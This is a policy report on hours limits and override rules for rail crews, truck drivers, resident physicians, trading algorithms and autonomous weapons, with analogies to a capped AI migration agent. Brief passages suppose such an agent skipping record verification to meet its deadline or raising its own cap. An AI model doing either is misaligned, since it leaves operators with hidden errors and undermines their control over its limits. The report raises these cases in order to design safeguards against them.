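Congress set the limits for train crews by statute. The U.S. Code's *Nonapplication, exemption, and alternate hours of service regime* and the section after it forbid a railway to "require or allow" a train employee to stay on duty for more than 12 consecutive hours. The word "allow" means that a railway can't accept a willing crew's offer to finish the trip. Employees must also have had 10 consecutive hours off in the previous 24, and the railway may phone them during that rest only to tell them of an emergency. Their total service may not exceed 276 hours a month.

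Suppose a crew reports at 06:00 and at 18:00 is still 40 miles from the terminal, behind a queue of other trains. Any work connected with moving the train counts as duty, so the crew must park it by 18:00. The railway sends a relief crew by van, which arrives at 19:30 and gets the first crew to the terminal at 21:00. The law treats those last three hours, known as limbo time, as neither on duty nor off duty. Duty and limbo time total 15 hours, so the railway must add three hours to the usual 10 hours of rest, and the first crew can't start again until 10:00 the next day.

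Because of the stop, the railway needs a second crew and a van, the first crew starts its next shift later, and the train stands on the line for at least an hour and a half. The railway can avoid much of this by planning shorter trips or sending the relief crew earlier. Limbo time after a full 12-hour shift normally may not exceed 30 hours a month, so the railway could do this to the same crew ten times a month. Congress added that cap in 2008. Without it, the 12-hour limit would do little to stop a railway from leaving tired crews in a siding until a van was free.

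Such a strict limit is practical because a parked train mostly causes delay. The hours rules still do not apply to a casualty, an unavoidable accident, an act of God, or a delay whose cause the railway did not know and could not have foreseen when the employee left the terminal. A crew that left at 06:00 must stop at 18:00 if the railway already knew about the queue of trains ahead, but may continue if a rockslide blocked the line at 17:00. The statute sets no ceiling on the extra hours.

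Crews of wreck and relief trains may work up to four extra hours in any 24 during an emergency. The emergency ends when the track is clear and the line is open. Signal repairers may also work up to four extra hours in an emergency, but never for routine maintenance. The railway decides whether any of these exceptions applies, without an official's approval, and may have to defend its decision later. The law therefore limits the grounds for an override but does not name a person accountable for it.

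The Secretary of Transportation can also exempt a railway, but unlike the relief IndiGo received, this exemption is open only to operators with no more than 15 covered employees. It requires a full hearing, lasts for a fixed period and is reviewed at least once a year. Even then, nobody may work more than 16 hours in 24.

### The truck driver's own extension

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) limits truck drivers' hours in Part 395 of its regulations. After 10 consecutive hours off, a driver carrying freight may drive for up to 11 hours. She must also do all her driving within 14 hours of coming on duty, a period that FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* calls the driving window. If she starts at 06:00, she must stop driving by 20:00, although she may do other work after that. The window normally keeps running while she waits. If a warehouse takes four hours to unload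 her truck and she spends another hour on inspections and fuel, she has nine hours left for driving.

If the driver meets snow, fog or unusual traffic that neither she nor her dispatcher could reasonably have known about beforehand, she may extend both limits by up to two hours without approval from her employer or the regulator. This makes sense because she can see the road, and stopping on the shoulder in a snowstorm may be more dangerous than driving on to a truck stop. But she may also lose money by stopping. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) notes that carriers, shippers, receivers and brokers may not pressure drivers to break safety rules. That ban doesn't remove her own financial incentive to keep driving.

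### An emergency exemption that lasted 31 months

Under section 390.23 of the regulations, an emergency declaration suspends some rules for drivers giving direct assistance, and carriers do not have to apply for the exemption.

President Trump declared a national emergency over the coronavirus on 13 March 2020, and FMCSA issued its own declaration the same day. Transport Topics' *FMCSA Issues HOS Relief for Coronavirus Assistance* reports that the agency had never granted relief nationwide before. The exemption suspended rules on hours and vehicle equipment, but not those on commercial licences or drugs. FMCSA expanded it five days later and again in April. Lockridge (2020), in *FMCSA Extends COVID-19 Emergency Declaration for Trucking*, reports that the agency extended it further in May and that many eligible fleets were choosing not to use it.

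FMCSA kept some safeguards. Its *Extension of Emergency Declaration 2020-002* (2021) required carriers to report any recordable crash under the exemption within 24 hours. A driver who switched from relief work to ordinary loads had to take a 10-hour break once the combined time reached 14 hours, so the exemption could not lengthen an ordinary working day. In September 2021 the agency narrowed the exemption to cover only the limits on hours.

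Meanwhile, the list of eligible goods had become fairly broad. It included supplies for people affected by the "consequences" of the pandemic, and FMCSA (2022) confirmed in February of that year that new cars and the parts to build them could qualify. The agency later described the exemption as limited to goods tied to human health and safety, such as vaccines and food, a description that new cars do not easily fit.

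Extensions had usually lasted 90 days, but the final one, on 31 August 2022, lasted only 45 (Overdrive's *FMCSA extends COVID-19 hours of service waiver a shorter-than-usual 45 days* (2022)). CDLLife (2022) quotes the agency's reasons: the president's declaration was still in place, supply chains were still strained, and reports showed "substantial ongoing use of the regulatory relief". The last reason is a poor one, because carriers will use relief from a costly limit for as long as it is available, whether or not an emergency requires it. Similarly, an engineer who found her colleagues raising the migration agent's cap every night would learn only that the cap was inconvenient.

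FMCSA then asked for public comment and let the exemption expire on 15 October. Such relief is initially limited to 30 days, but this exemption had lasted 946 days, whereas IndiGo's ended on its original date.

Nobody knows whether the pandemic exemption caused crashes. In its *Clarification to the Applicability of Emergency Exemptions* (2023), FMCSA acknowledges that it has no quantitative evidence of harm and that its pandemic data are too limited for a safety analysis. The agency began collecting data on how carriers used the exemption only in September 2021, 18 months after the exemption began. Crash reports could not make up for the missing data, because calculating a crash rate also requires the number of trips.

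### Shorter relief, and a proposal to lengthen it again

That 2023 rule narrowed automatic relief. When a state governor or FMCSA declares an emergency, drivers giving direct assistance are now exempt only from the limits on hours, and for up to 14 days instead of 30. Local emergencies still bring five days of relief. Driver shortages, strikes and other market conditions no longer qualify unless they immediately threaten human life. FMCSA had seen one emergency exemption cover all interstate shipments in December, partly to get more toys into shops for Christmas, and another cover gasoline shipments to encourage travel.

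FreightWaves' *FMCSA cuts back on relief for drivers during emergencies* quotes Republican lawmakers who called the change "a solution in search of a problem", while the Truck Safety Coalition said it closed a "dangerous loophole". The lawmakers were right that the agency lacked evidence of harm. FMCSA replied, in effect, that anyone who wants to suspend a safety rule should justify it. That is reasonable, since the regulator had collected so little data on the suspensions.

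However, the new limits would not have shortened the pandemic exemption. A presidential declaration still suspends the full set of rules for 30 days, and FMCSA can still extend any exemption any number of times. It must set a new expiry date each time and may now require carriers to report their use of the exemption.

In January 2026 FMCSA proposed restoring the 30-day limit on relief under governors' declarations. According to the Federal Register (2026), FMCSA had received six petitions objecting that 14 days was too short, and responders had needed longer after the collapse of Baltimore's Key Bridge and after two hurricanes in North Carolina. Paperwork is a weak reason for the change, since FMCSA had estimated that about 50 requests a year would cost carriers $1,011 and the government $1,589. Timing is a better reason, because responders had to request more time before they knew how much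 they needed, and some decisions came just before the relief ran out. A rule that kept relief in force while a request was pending would solve this without doubling the limit for every emergency.

### What happened when the logs became harder to falsify

For decades truck drivers recorded their hours on paper. Levinson recounts in *‘Data Driven’ Review* that truckers, their employers and their customers got around the hour limits whenever complying cost them money. In 2012 Congress required electronic logging devices, which connect to the engine and record when the truck moves. The mandate took effect on 18 December 2017, and strict enforcement began the following April. Trucks with pre-2000 engines are exempt.

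A driver can still correct her log, for example to add a forgotten lunch break, but she must add a note explaining the change. Her employer can propose a correction, but she must confirm it. The device keeps the original entry, and generally neither of them can shorten the driving time it recorded automatically. A log of overrides for an AI agent could work the same way. The engineer would add her reason, and the log would keep the original count of hours and dollars.

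The device makes the record harder to falsify, but it doesn't stop the truck after 11 hours. The limit is still soft as this report uses the term, and inspectors enforce it by checking logs at the roadside.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, studied the mandate's effects. According to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, their data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. They compared changes in violations and crashes at small carriers with those at a control group of eight large carriers, which already used the devices and so were little affected by the mandate. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the mandate explains the difference.

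Compliance clearly improved. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an MHL News article by the three researchers on an earlier version of the work, reports that 10.6% of inspections of single-truck operators found intentional hours violations before the mandate, compared with 8.0% during light enforcement and 6.0% under strict enforcement. The published paper puts the fall in these operators' hours violations at 43%.

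But the same single-truck operators also drove less safely. Their average weekly violations for speeding, following too closely and similar offences rose from 248 in 2017 to 356 in 2018, while those of large carriers rose by only 6.5%. The published estimate of the increase for single-truck operators is smaller, at 26%. In the earlier version, their average weekly crashes rose by 11.6%, while those of large carriers fell by a small, statistically insignificant amount. The government had forecast that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes a year.

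The evidence on crashes is weaker than the evidence on compliance. Hours violations fell when the mandate began and again when enforcement tightened, so the mandate very likely caused the drop. The crash data cover less than nine months after the mandate, and small carriers may have differed from the eight large ones in other ways, although the researchers accounted for shipment volumes and the number of registered carriers. Their paper concludes only that small carriers' crashes did not fall relative to large carriers' and may have risen. Balthrop went further in a university press release, saying that the rise in unsafe driving likely caused more accidents. It is safer to conclude that the forecast benefit didn't appear in the first months.

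The drivers probably speed because most of them are paid by how much they deliver. A driver who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours at 60 miles an hour, and hide the extra hour, would now have to average about 65 to cover the same distance in 11. Balthrop told Heavy Duty Trucking that drivers were rushing to finish loads "in that hard window".

A stricter clock therefore reduces risk only if the worker can't make up the time in a more dangerous way. An AI agent has no wages to lose, but its training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks, and its instructions may stress the deadline. If the migration agent has 600,000 records left at 04:00 and must stop at 06:00, it could save time by no longer comparing each copied record with the original. It would then finish within its limit but leave the company with undetected errors. The trucking study concerns people, so experiments are needed to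 show whether agents do this. The company can still guard against it by having ordinary software reject any batch that has not passed the comparison, and by telling the agent that it is acceptable to stop safely with records left over.

### Testing more flexible hours

Scott and his colleagues suggested making the hours rules more flexible, partly because small carriers lose much of the 14-hour window waiting at loading docks. FMCSA is now testing this after earlier attempts in 2017 and 2021. It announced two pilot programmes in September 2025 and has finished a trial run of each with nine drivers (FMCSA, 2026). The full programmes should start in 2027, with 256 drivers in each for four months.

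One programme lets drivers split their 10 hours off into two periods, as long as they spend at least five consecutive hours of one in the truck's sleeping compartment. The other lets them pause the 14-hour window for up to three hours a day. The driver who started at 06:00 could drive until 23:00, but still for no more than 11 hours in total. The pause makes the window more like a cap on working time. However, drivers can also use the pause for time on duty at a pickup or delivery, so a driver who spent three hours helping to unload could still be driving 17 hours after starting work without having rested.

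Each programme will produce about 85 driver-years of data. That may be enough to compare sleep and alertness, but crashes are probably too rare to detect a modest change in how often they happen. FMCSA also plans to monitor shippers, who might keep drivers waiting longer once the wait no longer counts against the window.

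## Resident physicians: trials of strict and flexible limits

Hospitals have tested flexible working hours on a much larger scale than FMCSA plans to with truck drivers. Four randomised trials, published between 2004 and 2020, compared stricter and looser limits on the hours of resident physicians, doctors who have finished medical school and are training under supervision. First-year residents are often called interns. The results conflict, partly because the trials changed different things.

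### The limits, and the resident's right to stay

The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits American training programmes, sets the limits. Its *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) allows at most 80 hours of work a week, averaged over four weeks or a single rotation (a posting to one ward or clinic), whichever is shorter. Clinical work from home and second jobs as a doctor count towards the 80 hours. A programme may schedule up to 24 hours of continuous clinical work. The resident may then spend up to four more hours handing over patients or attending teaching, but may not take on new patients. Residents must have 14 hours off after 24 hours on call in the hospital, and one day in seven free, on average.

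The weekly limit is high by international standards. New Zealand has had a 72-hour limit since 1985, and the European Union's 48-hour limit has covered doctors in training since 2000, according to *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, the protocol for one of the trials.

Averaging each rotation separately also lets a resident work four 100-hour weeks in a row, two at the end of one rotation and two at the start of the next. The NRC closed the same gap for nuclear workers with a rolling average. ACGME forbids a rolling average for residents because a programme could use it to mask an excessive rotation by averaging it with a light one. Applying the limit to both the per-rotation average and the rolling average would prevent both problems.

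ACGME does not relax the limits when a hospital is short of staff or has unusually many patients, so a hospital could not get the relief that IndiGo received when it had too few pilots. A programme can request up to 88 hours a week on a particular rotation for a sound educational reason, but its own institution must approve the request before an ACGME committee considers it. In February 2026 ACGME suspended enforcement of this provision while it rewrites the requirements. The 80-hour limit remains in force, but it is unclear whether the committees still grant exceptions.

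The most unusual override lets the resident herself decide to stay past the limit. Suppose she starts work at 07:00 on Monday. Her scheduled work must end by 07:00 on Tuesday, and her handovers by 11:00. If one of her patients becomes unstable at 10:30, she may hand over all the others and stay with him without anyone's approval. If she leaves at 15:00, she has been on duty for 32 hours. She may also stay to comfort a patient or family, or for a rare educational event. The rule sets no maximum for such a stay, but the hours count towards her 80-hour weekly limit.

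Like the resident, a truck driver in a snowstorm can extend her own hours, though only by two. The case for letting the resident decide is that she knows the patient and what he would lose if she left. But she also has to judge her own fitness after more than a day on duty, when her judgement may be poor. A nuclear plant would require a supervisor to assess her face to face. In the database migration, the equivalent would be an agent that raised its own cap because it judged the remaining records worth finishing.

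Programmes must ensure that nobody coerces a resident into staying. This is hard to check, because the senior doctors who might want residents to stay also evaluate them. Residents don't have to give a written reason for staying. An earlier version of the rule required one, and in *ACGME Clinical and Educational Work Hour Standards*, emergency-medicine teachers complain that documenting each exception burdened residents and often felt like a punishment. But without a record, a programme can't easily tell whether residents stay for rare emergencies or because the ward depends on their extra hours.

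### Thirty-hour shifts in intensive care

The national 80-hour limit dates from 2003. The following year, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues published a randomised trial that compared 30-hour shifts with 16-hour shifts for interns in intensive care. *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education*, a review from Japan, reports that the interns worked 77 to 81 hours a week on the long schedule and 63 on the short one. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) reports that the interns made 36% more serious errors on the long schedule.

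The trial is good evidence that the long schedule caused errors in that setting. But it shortened both the shifts and the work week, so it can't show which change mattered more.

Laboratory studies also suggest that long shifts are dangerous. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* cites a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which performance on a wide range of tests fell by 1.5 standard deviations after less than 30 hours awake. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person would fall to about the 7th percentile of rested people. The effect was smaller for residents than for non-doctors. The same paper cautions against using test scores, or errors that hurt nobody, as measures of harm to patients. Nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors catch many of a tired resident's mistakes.

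In 2011 ACGME limited interns to 16-hour shifts. It let more senior residents keep working up to 28 hours, including the time for handovers.

### Two large trials of flexible hours

The next two trials tested whether programmes could safely go without the shift limits if they kept the 80-hour week. The first trial, FIRST, randomised nearly 120 surgical programmes to follow the standard rules or to set their own shift lengths and time off between shifts. Lark, Airhart and colleagues summarise the results in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Work Hour Requirements*, an evidence review that ACGME commissioned and published in October 2025. Two of the five reviewers also wrote the original FIRST paper.

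In FIRST, deaths within 30 days were no worse in the flexible programmes, by the trial's standard. But residents in those programmes used the flexibility only once or twice a month, mostly to care for patients. FIRST therefore shows that allowing longer shifts did little measurable harm, not that frequent long shifts are safe. Landrigan and colleagues add that first-year surgical residents mostly work outside the operating theatre, so their tiredness might not affect surgical results much.

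Interns in the flexible programmes also reported exceeding 80 hours a week more often than those in the standard ones. Both groups were supposed to have the same weekly limit, so relaxing one limit may have made another harder to enforce.

The second trial, iCOMPARE, covered 63 internal-medicine programmes in the 2015–2016 academic year. *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules* (Silber, Bellini and colleagues, 2019) reports its effects on patients. According to NEJM Journal Watch, both the flexible and standard groups kept the 80-hour week, the weekly day off and the limit of one night on call in every three.

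iCOMPARE was a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new arrangement is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin was one percentage point of 30-day mortality. Becker's Hospital Review's *Longer resident shifts don’t threaten patient safety, study finds* gives the death rates:

| Programmes | Year before the trial | Trial year |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible hours | 12.6% | 12.5% |
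| Standard hours | 12.7% | 12.2% |

Mortality fell by 0.1 percentage points in the flexible group and 0.5 in the standard group. The difference of 0.4 points was small enough for the flexible hours to pass the trial's test, and it may well be due to chance. A real difference of that size would mean four more deaths per 1,000 patients under flexible hours, which most people would consider important. The trial is evidence against an increase of ten or more deaths per 1,000, but not against a smaller one. Landrigan and colleagues consider the trial too small to settle the question.

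Flexible hours did not pass the same kind of noninferiority test for 30-day readmissions or unusually long hospital stays. That doesn't show they made either worse, because a trial can be too imprecise to rule out harm. Lark and colleagues say there were no significant differences in these outcomes, which is compatible with failing the test but sounds more reassuring.

A separate part of iCOMPARE measured sleep, and HealthDay (2019) reports that residents' average sleep was also noninferior under flexible hours. However, residents can sleep very little on some nights without lowering their average if they make up the sleep later, and that later sleep does not help the patients they treated while tired.

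Results from non-randomised studies are less consistent. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients*, a meta-analysis, combines 25 studies of 30-day mortality and finds that the odds of death were 11% lower after hospitals shortened shifts. But most of these studies were not randomised, and general improvements in medicine could explain a fall in deaths over several years. The association disappeared outside surgery when studies lasting more than five years were excluded. The two randomised trials showed no significant effect.

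FIRST and iCOMPARE therefore support letting programmes vary shift length under a weekly cap on hours. They provide no evidence for removing the cap, because it applied to both groups in both trials. ACGME reached roughly this conclusion in 2017, when it withdrew the 16-hour shift limit for interns but kept the 80-hour weekly cap.

### Why shorter shifts brought more errors

In the fourth trial, ROSTERS, Landrigan and colleagues hoped to confirm the 2004 result in six children's intensive care units between 2013 and 2017, but they found the opposite of what they expected. Each unit served as its own comparison, using its existing schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, for one period and a schedule with shifts of at most 16 hours for another, in random order. The units had four months to get used to each schedule before eight months of measurement.

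To find errors, doctors followed the residents day and night for a total of 72,102 hours, and nurses reviewed patients' charts. Other doctors, who didn't know which schedule was in use, then classified each suspected error. An error counted as serious if it harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so.

| | Long shifts | Short shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' working hours per week | 68.4 | 61.9 |
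| Residents' hours of sleep per week | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| 24-hour periods with under 4 hours' sleep | 25% | 9% |
| Patients per resident | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Residents' serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |
| All serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 131.5 | 181.3 |

Residents on the short shifts slept more but made more serious errors. The raw rate was 23% higher, and 53% higher after the researchers adjusted for differences between units and periods.

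Workload is the most likely explanation. Each resident had 31% more patients on the short schedule, mainly because fewer residents were present at a time. In Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*, Landrigan names workload as a major cause of the errors. In the table, errors not attributed to residents (the total minus the residents' errors) rose 60%, from 52.5 to 84.2 per 1,000 patient-days. This offers some further support, because the residents' own fatigue can't explain that rise, but a shortage of residents might, if other staff had to do more of their work.

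The results also varied greatly between units. Errors rose in three, changed little in two and fell in one. The three where they rose had the most patients per resident to begin with, and the one where they fell had the fewest. The pattern is suggestive, but the researchers looked for it after seeing the results, and six units is a small sample.

ROSTERS also estimated how short shifts would have affected errors if workloads had been equal. Short shifts cut errors by 46% in one version of the calculation and by 26% when workloads were sorted into four groups, but increased them by 32% when workloads were sorted into three. Because the result depends so much on this technical choice, ROSTERS can't establish that short shifts would have been safer with enough staff. It does show that a hospital can shorten shifts, let its residents sleep more and still make care worse.

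The truck drivers who sped up to fit their trips into 11 hours had a similar problem, because their limit also reduced the hours without reducing the work.

### The risk of handing over

A second possible explanation is that shorter shifts require more handovers. During a five-day stay, a patient changes doctors five times if doctors work 24-hour shifts and ten times if they work 12-hour shifts. Information can be lost at each handover. For example, a doctor who has watched a patient since noon may have noticed his blood pressure drifting down, while the doctor who takes over at 20:00 sees a reading that is still just within the normal range.

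Suppose one handover in 50 loses something important. The chance of at least one such loss during the stay is about 10% with five handovers and 18% with ten. Whether the shorter shifts are still worthwhile depends on how many errors they prevent by keeping doctors rested. The answer could easily differ between a busy intensive care unit and a quiet ward.

Lark and colleagues suggest that extra handovers may have contributed to the errors in ROSTERS. The effect of these handovers was probably limited, because most patients already changed doctors every evening on the long schedule. The short schedule added an evening handover only for patients whose daytime doctor would otherwise have stayed overnight on a long shift. All six units also had an established handover procedure before the trial started.

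ACGME requires programmes to use structured handovers, check that they work and train residents to do them well. It also tells programmes to arrange schedules to minimise handovers, which is important because even a well-designed handover passes on only what the departing doctor thinks to mention. An AI agent that continues from a shortened history can lose an instruction in much the same way.

### Consent and residents' welfare

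Trials that randomise whole programmes raise a problem of consent. In ROSTERS, residents agreed in writing to the collection of identifiable data about them. The units told patients' families about the trial, and ethics boards waived consent for the patient safety data. But residents on rotation in a unit had to work whichever schedule was in force, and children there received care under it.

One reply is that individual consent to a schedule is impractical because the same doctors treat every patient on a ward. Hospitals also routinely change rosters without asking patients, and ACGME had applied the 16-hour limit to all interns before any large trial tested it. These arguments are fairly convincing for patients, since nobody knew which schedule was safer. They are less convincing for interns in FIRST and iCOMPARE, because ACGME waived for the trials a protection that interns elsewhere still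 had, and the interns themselves faced the risk of driving home exhausted.

Long hours seem to put residents themselves at risk. Lark and colleagues describe several surveys in which residents who worked longer weeks or more extended shifts reported more needlestick injuries and lapses of attention. Those who combined extended shifts with weeks of more than 80 hours also reported more car crashes. The size of the effect is uncertain because residents may have misremembered these events, and those who worked longest may have differed in other ways. A trial that measures only patients' deaths would miss these harms.

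Residents disagreed about flexible hours. In FIRST, they were about equally satisfied with their well-being and education under both sets of rules, and only 13% of all the surgical residents preferred the standard hours. But those in flexible programmes reported that their hours had a worse effect on their lives outside work. Support for flexibility grew with seniority, perhaps because interns gained the least from it. In iCOMPARE, interns in flexible programmes were more often dissatisfied with their education than those in standard programmes. Surgical residents' approval is therefore weak evidence of what interns or doctors in other specialties would choose.

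The consumer group Public Citizen wants the government to replace ACGME's limits with stricter ones. Its *CMS Punts on Work-Hour Reform for Resident Physicians* describes petitions that the group and the American Medical Student Association submitted in May 2025. The two groups asked for a limit of 80 hours in every week without averaging, a full day off each week, and shifts of at most 16 hours "with no exceptions". The shift limit would abolish residents' right to stay longer with an unstable patient.

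The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs the largest public health insurance programmes, declined the petition in May 2026, replying that ACGME was well placed to balance patient safety against training. OSHA, the workplace-safety regulator, has not decided yet, but it rejected similar petitions from 2001 and 2010.

The petitioners have a good argument on residents' welfare, which the mortality results don't weaken. Their case on patient safety is weaker after ROSTERS, unless hospitals also hire enough people to keep workloads down. Landrigan and colleagues similarly criticize ACGME's 2011 limits for coming without firm limits on workload or money for more staff.

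ACGME now proposes to loosen its limits slightly. Its proposed *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), posted on 8 September, would take effect in July 2028. It keeps the 80-hour week and the 24-hour shift with four extra hours, but cuts the rest required after 24 hours on call from 14 hours to 12. The deadline for comments is 23 October. The trials provide little evidence about the shorter rest period. FIRST let programmes both shorten the time off between shifts and lengthen the shifts, so its results can't isolate the effect of losing two hours of rest.

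## Trading algorithms and autonomous weapons: limits on machines

Trading algorithms and autonomous weapons have limits because they can do a great deal of damage before anyone understands what is happening, whereas pilots, truck drivers and resident physicians have limits on their hours largely because people tire. Financial regulators make firms limit what their software can buy and sell, and the US military requires its autonomous weapons to finish an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. Both sets of rules allow overrides, but of different things.

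### Limits on orders

A trading algorithm is software that decides when to buy or sell shares, at what price and in what quantity. It can send thousands of orders to an exchange in the time a person takes to read one.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) governs firms in the EU that use trading algorithms. Article 15 requires four checks on orders before they reach the exchange. A price collar blocks an order priced outside set bounds, such as an offer of €500 for a share that trades at €50. A maximum order value limits the money in one order, and a maximum volume limits the number of shares. Both are necessary because an order for two million shares at five cents each is worth only €100,000 but could still overwhelm the market for a small company's shares. The fourth check limits how many messages the firm sends to submit, change or cancel orders.

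A trader could get past the maximum order value by splitting one large order into several small ones, so the firm must also set limits on its overall market and credit risk and block orders that could breach them. Each order counts towards the pre-trade limits as soon as the firm sends it, so an algorithm can't exceed them by sending a thousand orders before the first completed trade is counted.

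The regulation leaves each firm to set its own risk limits according to factors such as its capital, its strategy and how long it has traded by algorithm. Article 12 also requires a kill function that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its orders that exchanges have not yet executed, though it can't reverse completed trades.

The American equivalent is Rule 15c3-5, which the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls that prevent orders from exceeding preset credit or capital thresholds, both for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The controls must also block duplicate orders and orders with an erroneous price or size. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.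 This makes one named person answerable for the whole system, but the rule doesn't specify a kill function or a procedure for releasing a blocked order.

### Releasing a blocked order

The EU regulation does specify such a procedure. Suppose a pension fund asks an investment firm to sell €60 million of shares before the market closes. The firm's maximum order value is €20 million, so its software blocks the order. Under Article 15, the firm may still send the order if its risk management function verifies it and a designated individual authorises it. The firm may use this procedure only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. If the fund places another €60 million order the next morning, the software should block it too.

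This is a fairly good design. The limit stays at €20 million for everything else, and the trader who wants the commission can't release the order alone. As with a nuclear plant's waiver, checking and authorising are separate steps. But Article 15 doesn't define exceptional circumstances or require a written reason, and it doesn't expressly stop a firm from designating the head of the desk that would profit from the trade.

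The procedure also works only if the order can wait. While two people examine it, the fund risks only a worse price. The procedure suits a single large order, but nobody could examine each order from an algorithm that sends hundreds every second.

For those, the more important control is the execution throttle, which switches the system off after a strategy has repeated a preset number of times. The system stays off until a designated staff member re-enables it. Article 15 does not require risk management to verify the decision to re-enable, or limit that decision to exceptional circumstances. This is odd, because releasing a blocked order lets one order through, while re-enabling a strategy lets through everything it does until the throttle next trips. The likely reason is that throttles sometimes trip on busy days when nothing is wrong. Like the staff member who re-enables a strategy, the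 engineer who restarts the migration agent at 02:00 approves a batch of future actions she has not seen.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The US rule had applied for about a year when Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software error. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what happened. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

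On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange started a new programme for small investors' orders. To take part, Knight had written new code for its order router, a program that divides each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The router ran on eight servers, and a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of them. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so when orders with that setting arrived, the eighth server ran Power Peg while the other seven ran the new code.

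Power Peg originally had a limit that counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped trading when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg. Without the count, the server kept sending orders after a customer's order was complete.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of other shares, which it would have to buy back.

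Several safeguards could have limited this, but each one had a gap:

| Safeguard | Why it did not stop the trading |
|---|---|
| Count of shares traded per customer order | Knight had disconnected it from Power Peg in 2005 |
| Limit on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It didn't cover orders received before the opening for the opening auction, which included the 212 |
| $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected | Nothing blocked new orders when the account exceeded it |
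| Capital threshold for the whole firm | Knight had none that could automatically block orders |
| Screen showing the firm's positions | It gave no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy |
| 97 automatic emails about a Power Peg error, sent before the market opened | Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them |

The two sets of positions came to $6.65 billion. If they grew at an even pace, they passed the $2 million limit in less than a second. Senior staff noticed a large volume of positions building up when the market opened, but even someone who knew the limit by heart could not have reacted in time. On the same assumption, an automatic stop after one minute would have left Knight with about $150 million of positions. Knight already had automatic stops that shut down some of one trading group's strategies when their losses passed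 a limit, but it had not connected one here.

The episode lasted less than an hour, so only an extremely short run-time limit would have helped. A limit on repetitions would have worked much better. Each customer order led to nearly 19,000 trades on average, so a cap of 1,000 trades per order would have prevented about 95% of them.

The staff also made things worse by removing the new code, which they believed was at fault, from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began running Power Peg as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. Disconnecting it would have stopped further trades but wouldn't have been a safe stop, since Knight would still have held the positions it had already acquired.

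In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones. A capital threshold protects these investors only indirectly, because it is based on what the firm can afford to lose.

The chief executive's signature had not helped much. Because of a drafting error nobody noticed, the certificate signed that March stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have certified that the controls complied. More seriously, the staff who had reviewed the controls never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so the chief executive could not judge that risk. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described in a press release as the first enforcement action under the rule.

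### Time and place in Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets American policy on autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Testing and training must give the military sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

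A commander might send a drone into a valley to destroy a mobile radar. She allows it 40 minutes, because friendly troops will enter the valley after an hour. If the drone hasn't found the radar by then, it must abandon the search or contact the operator. If the enemy is jamming its radio, it must abandon the search. An agent that can't reach anyone when its cap expires could follow the same rule.

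The directive sets no maximum duration or area, because a limit that is reasonable over empty ocean would be reckless in a town. It also doesn't restrict how often an operator may let a weapon continue, or require the operator to record why.

The directive does not apply to mines, for which a time limit would matter most because they can stay active for years. It also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, which resemble the agents that attacked Hugging Face much more than drones do.

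### The waiver for urgent military need

Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. At the first review, the officials must verify that the design meets the requirement on time and area. Some defensive weapons are exempt, such as an operator-supervised system that protects a ship by shooting down incoming missiles.

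In cases of "urgent military need", any of these four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the weapon must still meet the requirement on time and area and undergo testing and a legal review. But the three officials no longer have to verify any of this, even though hurried programmes may most need that check.

The waiver clause sets no expiry date and doesn't require written reasons or a later review. The White House has since set stricter conditions for a less dangerous kind of waiver. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies. An agency head may grant an exception for at most a year and must report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

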